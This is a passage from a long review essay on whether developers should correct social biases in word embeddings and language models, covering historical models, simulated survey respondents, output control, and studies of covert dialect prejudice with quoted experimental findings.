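The claim that bias is meaning is harder to defend. Schmidt objected that it treats similarity between vectors as meaning. An embedding is only a compressed table of which words occur near which, so it proves nothing about meaning to anyone who doubts that such a table captures it. For example, "hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors. Schmidt suggested that if the vectors are fairly arbitrary, engineers may as well change them to make them work better.

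A competent speaker has to know the common associations of words, but doesn't seem to need to share all of them. An entomologist who loves beetles understands "beetle" as well as anyone, although she doesn't associate insects with unpleasantness, as most people do. But if she didn't know that most people dislike insects, she would struggle to see why "cockroach" is an insult. A word vector can't represent the difference between knowing about an association and sharing it, because it stores only how close words are to one another.

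Much of the argument therefore still holds for word embeddings. It is weaker for large language models, which can in principle represent "many people think women drive badly" separately from "women drive badly". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues themselves hoped for systems that would separate perception from action. Others have since developed this idea into the third position, output control.

### Recognising abuse

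In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the computer scientist Goldberg (2021) agreed with most of what Bender and colleagues had written but considered their view of how models should behave one-sided. He argued that building a model to reflect its data as they are was at least as legitimate as building it to reflect the world as its developers believe it should be.

Goldberg's main example is a model whose developers removed all slurs from its vocabulary and training text. Such a model could not recognise a slur in a message it was supposed to block. He extends the point to subtler habits, such as writing "woman doctors" or "both genders", and to the coded phrases that politicians use to signal to prejudiced voters. Scholars who study political speech need a model that has learned these phrases. Novelists and rappers use offensive words too, and he asks why a model shouldn't write misogynist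 stories if Charles Bukowski could. He accepts that such output is often, perhaps usually, inappropriate, but would rather restrict it case by case in the finished application.

Rathi and Radford cite studies in which models trained without toxic text became worse at recognising it, which supports the case for leaving learned representations alone. Klein points out in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* that C4's blocklist also excluded criticism of the listed words and discussions by people who might want to reclaim them. A model trained on the remaining text would have had fewer explanations of why a slur hurts to learn from.

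However, one model doesn't have to do both jobs. A developer could train a text generator on filtered text and a separate detector on abusive text. Goldberg's example shows only that some models need slurs in their training data. It is also a better argument against filtering than against correcting vectors, since neutralizing "nurse" leaves every slur in the vocabulary. Correction might still make subtler prejudice harder to detect. If a system's vectors no longer link nursing with women, it has less information for recognizing the prejudice when a teacher tells a girl that she'd make a better nurse than doctor.

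### The replies to Goldberg

In the comments below Goldberg's text, a reader posting as deving09 accused him of misreading the paper, saying that Bender and colleagues had never made the suggestions he was attacking and had raised many of the same objections in earlier work. Another reader, DeNeutoy, noted that the passage on harms is conditional, describing what follows if a model produces abusive text and people read it.

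The charge seems largely fair, since the paper's main advice on data was to document and curate it. The day after publishing his text, Goldberg added that some people might read the passage as a list of risks for a careful user to weigh, and that he did not object to that reading. But his question about what a model should reflect doesn't depend on whether he read Bender and colleagues correctly.

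DeNeutoy also raised an objection that Goldberg found harder to answer. DeNeutoy agreed that a model of language use should reflect how people use language, but doubted that a model trained on web text does so. It may amplify the biases in its data, and nobody had a clear way to check that it uses offensive language no more often than that language appears in its corpus.

A third reader, MadamePratolungo, accused Goldberg of treating "the data as it is" as if it were "the world as it is". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, associated Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent. She could see why an anthropologist studying the discussion site Reddit, or a screenwriter imitating its users, might want a model with all of Reddit's prejudices. She asked what good reason anyone else could have for wanting a text generator that misinforms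 people about Muslims.

Goldberg replied that he had meant only the data. Text from Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit, and he understood from historians and sociologists that they would be very interested in training a model that kept all the biases of its text. Where fairness matters, he was not convinced that developers should enforce it in the language model rather than elsewhere in the system. But when asked whether a model accurately reflects the language of its corpus, he conceded "probably not", because models probably exaggerate what is common and understate what is rare. He called this a fault that developers should fix. An unaltered model is therefore only an approximate record of its corpus, and some changes might make it more accurate.

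Another commenter, romanwerpachowski, defended large collections of text against the call for smaller, curated ones. He gave the example of a German credit dataset, often used in fairness research, with only 1,000 entries. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany, so a random sample of that size would include fewer than one on average. He also warned that people who select data by hand may replace biases that arise by chance with their own.

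### Models as instruments for studying the past

Historians and social scientists already use biased models to measure prejudice. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compared embeddings trained on American text from different decades of the twentieth century. It found that the link between men and words for competence weakened from the 1960s onwards, and that the link between Asians and dehumanising words such as "barbaric" declined over the century. Neutralising the words for competence in every decade's embeddings before the comparison would have removed their gender lean and hidden the first of these changes.

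In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, the literary historian Underwood turns this practice into a general argument. Historians rarely look for one balanced account of the past, because the people who wrote their sources took sides, and much of the work is comparing those sources. For historians, bias in a corpus is a reason to collect more corpora and train more models with different biases. A historian might train one model per newspaper and measure how far the models differ. Underwood grants that companies have a harder task when they offer a single model to the public, since it has to be acceptable to many audiences without amplifying harmful biases or filtering out minorities.

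Several teams have since trained language models only on old text. They start from scratch because a modern model cannot forget what happened later. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the Second World War. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably solve the problem. Göttlich and colleagues trained their Ranke-4B models on text from before fixed dates. They say that such models more reliably reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of a period, which would include its prejudices.

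The best-known model of this kind is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) warn that it reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend users. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, they deliberately left the prejudice in because removing it would distort the historical record, and added moderation and warnings to the public demonstration instead. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *A Language Model from 1913* with TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. They say it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview" and promise warnings and guardrails in future releases.

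Critics doubt that leaving the prejudice in makes such a model a faithful record. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, and it answered that it would not and that Black and white people should be kept apart. Many people in 1930 would have disagreed, but talkie was trained only on print, and they argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate its corpus. They write that talkie therefore represents the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". Talkie's makers described guardrails as putting a thumb on the scale, and these critics replied that the choice of texts had already tipped the scale.

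That objection applies strongly to a chatbot that invites the public to talk to 1930, but less to Underwood's comparative use, where a historian knows whose writing each model represents. Still, comparison can't supply voices missing from every corpus, however many models are used. Klein, who works on texts related to slavery, notes that first-hand accounts by enslaved people scarcely exist, because the powerful controlled who could write and what the archives kept.

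A model's biases are also more dangerous when scholars use it to interpret sources than when they study it as a source. In *'We can see a savage'*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Midjourney to interpret photographs from "human zoos", exhibitions that put colonised people on display. They analysed 3,800 captions and found the results disturbing. Attempts to correct bias can also misrepresent history. According to Times Higher Education, Google's Gemini produced an inaccurate picture of a German soldier from 1943, apparently in an attempt to meet present-day standards of diversity.

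### How well the historical models work

Underwood later led a team that tested whether models can represent the past (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Chronologic*). They wrote 866 questions about English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The questions call for a missing phrase or sentence, a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, or a fact or inference. Nearly all the correct answers come from books and papers of the period.

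One version of the test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct answer and to several wrong ones. The team ran it on three versions of talkie. The base model has had no training as a chatbot, while the instruction-tuned version has. The third is a "modern twin" with the same design, trained on web text. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each gave the correct answer the highest probability:

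| Version of talkie | Missing text | Passages by a given kind of writer | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, text before 1931 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, text before 1931 | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Modern twin, web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |

The base model beat its modern twin in every category, so a model's training text affects how well it captures a period. This supports training on unmodernised text, but it doesn't show that correcting one prejudice would make the model worse. To find out, researchers would have to weaken a single association in talkie and run the test again.

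The ranking changed when models wrote their own answers. On passages and lines of dialogue, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the instruction-tuned talkie 32.9, on a scale where authentic texts average 90. Modern models still exaggerate how the past differed from the present, filling nineteenth-century dialogue with "thee" and "thou" and making women too pious. Underwood and colleagues think the two tests measure different abilities. A student who wants a conversation needs one plausible answer, but a historian who wants to know how acceptable a piece of advice from a 1910 etiquette book was in different countries needs accurate probabilities, which no model yet provides reliably.

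### Simulated survey respondents

Accurate probabilities matter just as much to social scientists who want to use models in place of survey respondents. The researcher describes a person in the prompt, such as a retired farmer who votes for a certain party, asks a survey question, and repeats this for many imaginary people. The results are useful only if the imaginary farmers' answers match those of real farmers. If a model gave them all tolerant views, a researcher studying racism would conclude that there was little of it.

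The training that turns a model into an assistant could have this effect. A common method has people or another model compare pairs of answers, then makes the preferred kind more likely. In its standard mathematical form, the method aims for

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer *y* before this training, $r(y)$ is how highly the judges rate it, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose that 70% of one group and 50% of another agree with some statement, and that the original model reproduces both figures. If the judges' preference makes the odds of agreement ten times higher, the figures become

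$$\frac{0.7\times10}{0.7\times10+0.3}\approx 96\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5\times10}{0.5\times10+0.5}\approx 91\%$$

Both groups now look almost unanimous, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 5. The judges can cause this just by preferring one answer, without having either group or even politics in mind.

Underwood and colleagues mention the related risk that compressing many documents into one model makes them more alike than they were. They cite Bisbee and colleagues (2023) on synthetic survey data and Boelaert and colleagues (2024) on the "worldview" of language models.

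The recent experiments with talkie show how later training can change a model, though they concern historical knowledge and not opinions. Levine and colleagues tried to keep this training true to the period by using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judge the answers. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier, smaller version began speaking in lists after this training. The team admits that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. This may be why the instruction-tuned version did much worse than the base model on knowledge and inference in the probability test.

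The instruction-tuned model was much easier to question, however. When Luo and colleagues asked both versions about historical events before 1931, the base model gave the right year and some correct information for 2.9% of them, and the tuned model did so for 34.5%. Someone simulating a survey must therefore choose between a base model that seldom answers properly and a tuned one whose probabilities may have shifted. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with TypewriterLM by building its example answers only from words in an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". That limits modern language, but for a survey of living people, nobody has a comparable set of answers that is sure to be free of the developer's preferences.

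Heavily trained commercial models can still take on a specified perspective. Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 their questions with the descriptions of the writers shuffled, so that it answered as the wrong kind of person. Its score on passages and dialogue fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it had been using the correct descriptions. This is the best reply to the argument from simulated respondents, because it suggests that later training need not erase the differences between people. But the exaggerated piety of the fictional women suggests that a model may give each group a recognisable voice and still get its opinions wrong by making everyone in it too typical.

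### Never alter, or keep an unaltered copy

These four arguments can support the strong conclusion that developers should never alter learned representations, or the modest one that an unaltered version should remain available to people who need it.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues come closest to the strong claim, writing that fighting prejudice in the initial representation "will necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy". But they also say that debiasing "has its place", and their advice to choose corpora with little prejudice is hard to reconcile with their own argument. If removing a bias from the vectors destroys information, a corpus without that bias lacks the same information. Schmidt accepted that biased vectors are sometimes useful, but called the blanket objection to debiasing vectors before distribution a straw man.

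Goldberg holds the modest view, at least in his explicit conclusion. He asks only that people acknowledge "two kinds of LMs", both valid, and says the choice between them may depend on the use. Underwood also holds this view, given his concession about public services. The talkie and TypewriterLM teams refuse to clean prejudice out of their training text, but they accept safeguards around the models. Both teams do remove text from after their cutoff dates, because an accurate picture of the past requires it.

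Bolukbasi and colleagues could accept the modest claim too, since they admit that the original vectors may suit some applications better. The remaining disagreement is about which version most developers should get, and how easily anyone can get the other. The historian Benjamin Breen argues that language models are historical texts, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026). If so, developers could treat them as archivists treat an offensive manuscript, keeping the original and issuing an annotated edition for general readers.

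A model is easier to misuse than a manuscript, though, because people can build it into other software. When the makers of ml5.js, a free programming library, found racist language in their sample word2vec model, they withdrew the model, even though the library would not work until they had trained another. Klein cites this as a refusal that makes room for alternatives. Polay and colleagues complain that the version of talkie suited to serious research is also the one with no guardrails. According to a summary on daily.dev, the Ranke-4B team plans to release its models with a "responsible access framework" for sensitive historical content. This could give historians the original without making it the version that everyone else downloads.

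## The case for correcting what a model does, not what it has learned

A developer who leaves a model's associations alone still has to stop them from harming people. Supporters of output control would do this by constraining what the system says or decides, hoping to keep the information that correcting the vectors would destroy.

### Perception and action

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe AI as perception followed by action in the same 2016 draft where they equate bias with meaning. A model's learned representations are its perception of the world, and its answers or decisions are its actions, so they would rather change how a system acts than debias its vectors.

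Caliskan-Islam and colleagues take inspiration from people, who can absorb a stereotype and still behave decently. They cite an experiment by Lee in which participants' scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how well they cooperated. The researchers point out that people also learn explicit rules and facts, for instance that prejudice is bad, or that women were once confined to the home but no longer have to be. They suggest that AI systems may need a similar explicit memory, which developers could train or program to keep prejudice out of a system's behaviour. They had no algorithm for this and called for long-term research with cognitive scientists and ethicists.

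They also argue that a correction built into the representation is hard to adapt as ideas about what counts as prejudice change. A developer can rewrite a rule about outputs fairly quickly, but cannot recall vectors that other people have already copied into their programs.

Their slogan for all this is "awareness is better than blindness". It echoes *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2012 paper by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues about programs that classify individuals, such as applicants for a loan. Blindness in that setting means hiding an attribute such as race from the program, which fails if other data, such as a postcode, reveal it. Awareness means using what is known about people to judge how similar two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and then treating similar applicants similarly:

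$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is how much applicants *x* and *y* differ in ways relevant to the loan, and *D* is how much their chances of each outcome differ under the program *M*.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote about a model of a whole language, with no particular decision in mind. They use "blindness" to mean removing an association from that model, and "awareness" to mean keeping it so that the system can take it into account. They acknowledge that their usage and argument differ from those of Dwork and colleagues. As a result, the 2016 draft has no test of whether a system's action is fair, whereas the 2012 paper offers a condition that people can check once they agree on how to measure similarity.

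An example from Deery and Bailey shows how easily the two ideas overlap. Some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen, which stops prejudice from influencing the choice without changing anyone's mind. Deery and Bailey treat this as control at the output stage, but the screen works by hiding the player's gender, so it is also a kind of blindness. It can succeed because the sound of a violin probably reveals little about the player, whereas a piece of writing usually reveals much more about its author.

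### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey agree that developers should usually control outputs, but they don't think this makes the moral problem go away. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A model that accurately describes how people use language will reflect their prejudices.
2. If developers remove the prejudices from the model or its outputs, they often withhold information that is accurate and morally useful.
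3. If developers leave the prejudices in, the system may spread or amplify them.
4. Therefore, either choice has a moral cost.

Deery and Bailey call information morally useful when it helps people notice an injustice or hold someone responsible for it. For example, an employee who records her boss making sexist remarks needs a recording of what he actually said. But a system can repeat a prejudice to many more people than originally expressed it, and Deery and Bailey cite research showing that repetition makes claims more believable.

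Whether a developer faces this dilemma depends on whether the model is descriptively accurate, meaning true to actual usage, and whether its outputs are normatively correct, meaning as they ought to be. Deery and Bailey name the four combinations:

| | Outputs as they ought to be | Biased outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| Inaccurate model | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

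Utopia-land has no conflict between accuracy and fairness, but developers can't reach it until people stop expressing prejudice in the text that models learn from. In Fantasy-land the outputs are fair but don't reflect reality, though Deery and Bailey accept that this may sometimes be worthwhile if it counteracts the spread of bias. In Disaster-land the outputs are already inaccurate, so a developer can correct their bias without sacrificing accuracy. Fairness requires sacrificing accuracy only in Dilemma-land, and only if the outputs are biased because the model is accurate. If the bias has another cause, such as a programming error, the developer should simply fix that.

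A model may not fit neatly into one of these categories. Suppose that 90% of the nurses in a corpus are "she", that a model writes "she" for 99% of nurses, and that its developer considers 50% fair. Lowering the figure from 99% to 90% makes the model both fairer and more accurate. The developer faces a dilemma only below 90%, where making the model fairer makes it less accurate. Since Deery and Bailey require accuracy only in the relevant respect, the same model could be in Dilemma-land for nurses and in Disaster-land for an ethnic group that its corpus hardly covers. Developers would therefore have to judge each association separately.

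### How much correction each application permits

Deery and Bailey argue that the right amount of correction depends on what a system is for. Speech recognition should involve none, because the program has to write down exactly what someone says, even if it is "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave". They imagine a viewer with broken speakers who follows a speech by Donald Trump through live captions. If the captions turned it into an eloquent discourse on feminism, the viewer could not hold him to account for what he said.

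Translation leaves a little more room for correction, because most sentences have several acceptable translations. A sexist sentence should stay sexist in translation. But Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she", so a program that translates it into English often has to add a gender. In 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Of the 50 occupations they tried, most came out as "he" and about a quarter as "she", and the gender association of each occupation's word vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun.

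Google began offering both masculine and feminine translations of such sentences in 2018. Output control works best in cases like this, because the sentence alone doesn't settle the gender and the user can choose. Deery and Bailey showed the limits of this approach by adding context. They had the program translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." into Turkish and back, and the brother became "she". The stereotype had overridden the evidence in the text. This case poses no dilemma, because the fair translation was also the accurate one.

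A developer can choose among many accurate captions for an image. A photograph of a woman kitesurfing could be captioned "Woman sailing" or "Woman kitesurfing", or the caption could include the brand of the board and the strength of the wind. The system should never produce "A disobedient wife", even if its training data contained such captions. Ruling that caption out doesn't make the system less accurate, because nothing in the picture shows that she is disobeying anyone.

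Dialogue systems permit the most correction. If a user asks how obedient a proper wife should be, a chatbot should never reply with the line about slaves, but it might quote the line if the user asks what Aristotle thought. A filter that blocked the words would also block the quotation, so the control has to distinguish reporting a view from endorsing it. This is even harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because it may transcribe a speech, translate it and give advice in one conversation.

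Image search is harder to classify. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, and Suresh and Guttag report that Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion. Deery and Bailey note that the change might have removed evidence of the inequality. But they doubt that search results were ever accurate enough for the dilemma to arise, because the search engine's design and skilful users influence the rankings. The loss seems small in any case, because one woman among 20 pictures is a poor way to learn a statistic that anyone can look up, and a person searching for "CEO" may only want a picture for a presentation.

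### Can an accurate belief wrong someone?

The dilemma is modelled on one that philosophers discuss about people. Deery and Bailey quote Rima Basu, who imagines a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator of who is staff. If 80 of the 100 Black people in a club work there and 20 are guests, someone who assumes that any Black person is staff will usually be right but will insult the 20 guests. Ignoring skin colour treats the guests better but throws away evidence.

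Some philosophers consider this conflict tragic and impossible to resolve, a view best known from Tamar Gendler's 2011 paper on the costs of implicit bias. Katherine Puddifoot replied in 2017 that the conflict is rarer than it looks, because people who stereotype automatically also make mistakes about individuals. The program made the same kind of mistake in the Turkish nurse example, where its stereotype overrode the information in the text about John's brother.

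Basu and others go further and argue that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if it is well supported and the believer never acts on it. Critics object that beliefs should be judged only by the evidence for them, and that the wrong lies in how people treat each other. The critics' view fits output control well, because it allows keeping an accurate belief while behaving decently.

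A third view, called moral encroachment, tries to avoid the conflict by making the evidence needed for a belief depend on the moral stakes. A simple sum from decision theory gives the flavour of it. If wrongly taking a guest for staff is *k* times as bad as wrongly taking staff for a guest, the assumption is reasonable only when its probability is above

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the 80% in the example is enough. If insulting a guest is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold rises to 90%, and 80% is too low. This calculation is about when to act on an assumption, while moral encroachment is about when someone is justified in believing it.

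The threshold of evidence for claims about a person also favours controlling a language model's outputs. A vector that records how often writers call nurses "she" is not a claim about any particular nurse, so it is hard to see whom it could wrong. The problem arises when a system draws a conclusion about an individual. A translation system could therefore keep its statistics and estimate a 90% chance that an unidentified nurse is a woman, but still offer both pronouns because the evidence falls below the threshold. This works only if the system can recognise when it is drawing a conclusion about an individual.

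### Models that leave their makers' control

The wide reuse of released models is a reason to correct the vectors. It is also a serious objection to relying on output control because, as Deery and Bailey point out, a model's makers may never know about many of the applications built on it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every answer. Once it publishes the model's parameters, each later developer has to notice the problem, test for it and pay for a solution. Suppose 1,000 products use the same word vectors and 95% of their developers control the outputs well. That leaves 50 unfair products, whereas a successful correction to the vectors would reach all 1,000, provided it survived any further training. The maker of a word embedding also has no sentences or decisions to constrain, because the embedding outputs only lists of numbers.

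The makers of large language models can train a model to behave fairly before they release it, usually with human feedback that makes preferred answers more likely. This training changes the model's parameters, which blurs the distinction between correcting what it has learned and correcting what it does. But the training aims at behaviour, and the correction is released with the model. Its value depends on whether the model also behaves fairly in situations the training did not include.

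### Fair answers and covert prejudice

The best-known evidence that it may not comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers by recordings in different dialects. Their material included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. They asked a model to complete a sentence such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and the team compared the probabilities it gave to various adjectives. For the paired tweets, the strength of an adjective *x* can be measured as

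$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the African American English version of tweet *i* and $s_i$ is the standard one. If "lazy" is twice as likely after the first version as after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

Hofmann and colleagues compared the results with surveys in which Americans had chosen adjectives for African Americans, and with the models' own responses when asked about African Americans by name. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), lists the strongest associations:

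| Who or what responded | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| People asked about African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People asked about African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, given text in African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

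The dialect also affected simulated decisions. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was one text, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants described as having committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Real courts don't work this way, so these figures are evidence of prejudice but don't show its likely effect on sentencing. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

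To see what training on human feedback had changed, they compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from -2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. When dialect was the only clue, it went from -1.15 to -1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training had made the adjectives for the named group more favourable but left those for the dialect about as negative as before. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, but that would not explain why the adjectives improved only when the prompt named the group.

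These models are now several generations old. A year later, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models trained on human feedback, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 did very well on existing tests of bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But on a word-pairing test adapted from the Implicit Association Test, the eight models together showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one run, GPT-4 paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones.

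Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions. GPT-4, for example, wrote short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings, and some went the other way, favouring gay candidates over straight ones. The models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word pairings, which suggests that their training had covered questions that look like discrimination but not lists of words.

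### Does fairness training make a model blind?

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked why the two kinds of test disagree. They compared the original version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with the version Meta had trained to be a safe assistant. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to, say, a revolver. Others asked it to attach "black" or "white" to such words, where an unbiased model would choose "black" for negative words about half the time:

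| | Original model | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype when asked | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Attached "black" to the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The training reduced bias on one test and increased it on the other. Sun and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and found that the trained version mostly represented "black" and "white" in the pairing test as colours, while the original represented them about equally as colours and races. They think that safeguards against racism activate only when a model represents race. Consistent with this, replacing the activity for the two words with activity from a phrase about race lowered the bias of a smaller version from 97.3% to 71.2%.

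Sun and colleagues see this as a machine version of the "colour-blindness" of people who avoid mentioning race. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of the slogan from 2016, and awareness of race did reduce the bias. But if the model took "black" for a colour, pairing it with "agony" may reflect the old use of black for mourning and evil rather than an association with Black people. When the team used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model made the stereotyped choice only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected of an unbiased model. Tests that use names or dialect are therefore better evidence of racial prejudice than tests that use colour words, and GPT-4's perfect score on "black" and "white" seems weaker evidence of prejudice than it first did.

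### Retests in 2026

Several teams have since repeated these experiments on newer models, with mixed results. The dialect effect still appears. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the standard versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The gap generally widened when a model rated both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half. This matters for hiring, where a system may have to rank applicants against each other.

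Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side gap even larger. Kondapally and colleagues contrast this with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are fairer when race is stated explicitly. But that finding came from naming a group of people rather than a way of speaking, and developers may have trained their models to be careful only about groups. The models in the new experiment also rated the text, not its writer. The biggest gaps were for traits such as "articulation" and "incoherence", where ratings partly reflect a preference for standard grammar, while the gap for "determination" was negligible when the tweets appeared separately.

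Kondapally and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour directly by training Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model rated the versions separately, the training narrowed the gap between their scores for about half of the traits and widened it for others, including intelligence. When the model rated them side by side, the training widened the gap for more traits than it narrowed.

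On other kinds of prejudice, the difference between open and covert bias depends on the model. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias about transgender people when asked directly but mostly attached negative words to them in a pairing test. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found that all eight openly available models it tested were more biased when a question hinted at a person's group through typical characteristics than when it named the group. Three commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, had nearly the same bias scores either way. They often gave a definite answer when they should have said the information was insufficient, but their mistakes followed the stereotypes less closely.

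A covert association isn't always a prejudice. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* found that models associate this Dutch street language with people from migrant families, and that the association is stronger in larger and newer models. The human participants made the same association, in a timed test and when asked directly. Since Straattaal arose among young people in migrant communities, a model without that association would lack accurate information about Dutch.

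The most encouraging result for output control concerns models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* ran the word-pairing test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. A score of 0 is even-handed and 1 is fully stereotyped:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
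|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference in the other two. The experiment also included harmless associations. The neutral word "cause" tends to appear near bad things like damage and illness, for example, and "restore" near good ones. Reasoning left these associations as strong as before, so it had not simply made the models ignore the statistics of language. This resembles the deliberate step that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues hoped for in 2016, which would keep a prejudice out of the answer while the association remains.

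This is still only one test. A reasoning model may more easily recognise an unusual list of words as a test of bias than detect the effect of an applicant's grammar on its output. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warned that prejudice can return to debiased vectors through proxies. Dialect poses the same problem for outputs, because a rule against mentioning race doesn't prevent a model from giving a low score to someone who writes "ain't".

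An employer who knows about a particular proxy can do more. Suppose a system gives an applicant's text *t* the score $f(t)$, and $t'$ is the same text in the other dialect. The employer could use the average of the two:

$$\bar f(t)=\frac{f(t)+f(t')}{2}$$

Both versions then get the same score, whatever the model has learned about either dialect. This requires faithful translation in both directions, which current models may not provide. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested were more likely to continue African American English in standard English than in the original dialect. The method also requires someone who controls the decision and has considered dialect, and the makers of a released model cannot count on either.

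## Does an uncorrected model reflect the world, or even its own language?

Some people would leave a model's associations alone, and others would control only its outputs. Both want to keep information that correction might destroy. That justifies leaving the associations uncorrected only if they are accurate. A model might accurately reflect the text in its corpus, the language of the people who wrote that text, the language of people in general, or the world, and it can be accurate about one of these but not another.

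In this invented example, the share of nurses who are women changes a little at each step:

| Nurses | Share who are women |
|---|---|
| In the country's hospitals | 87% |
| In everything people say and write | 90% |
| In what people write on the web | 92% |
| In the corpus, after crawling and filtering | 91% |
| In stories the model writes | 97% |

The model's figure is ten points away from the hospitals' figure, but only six of those points arose after developers assembled the corpus. Errors can also cancel out, as they do between the third and fourth rows.

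### Fifty occupations and a correlation of 0.90

The best evidence that an uncorrected model reflects the world is the correlation of 0.90 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found between the gender associations of 50 occupation words and women's share of those jobs in the United States. To score each occupation, they compared its vector with those of eight female words, such as "sister" and "hers", and eight male ones. The score is the WEAT's association score for a single word, divided by the standard deviation of that word's similarities to all 16 words. They fitted a straight line to predict the percentage of women from the score. The labour statistics include multi-word job names such as "chemical engineer", but the embedding has vectors only for single words, so the team shortened such names to one word, such as "engineer", where possible and dropped the rest.

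The result does not depend on one corpus. The team also tested the Google News vectors, whose gender associations for occupations correlated at 0.88 with those from GloVe. Embeddings therefore contain information about the American workforce, although nobody trained them specifically on labour statistics.

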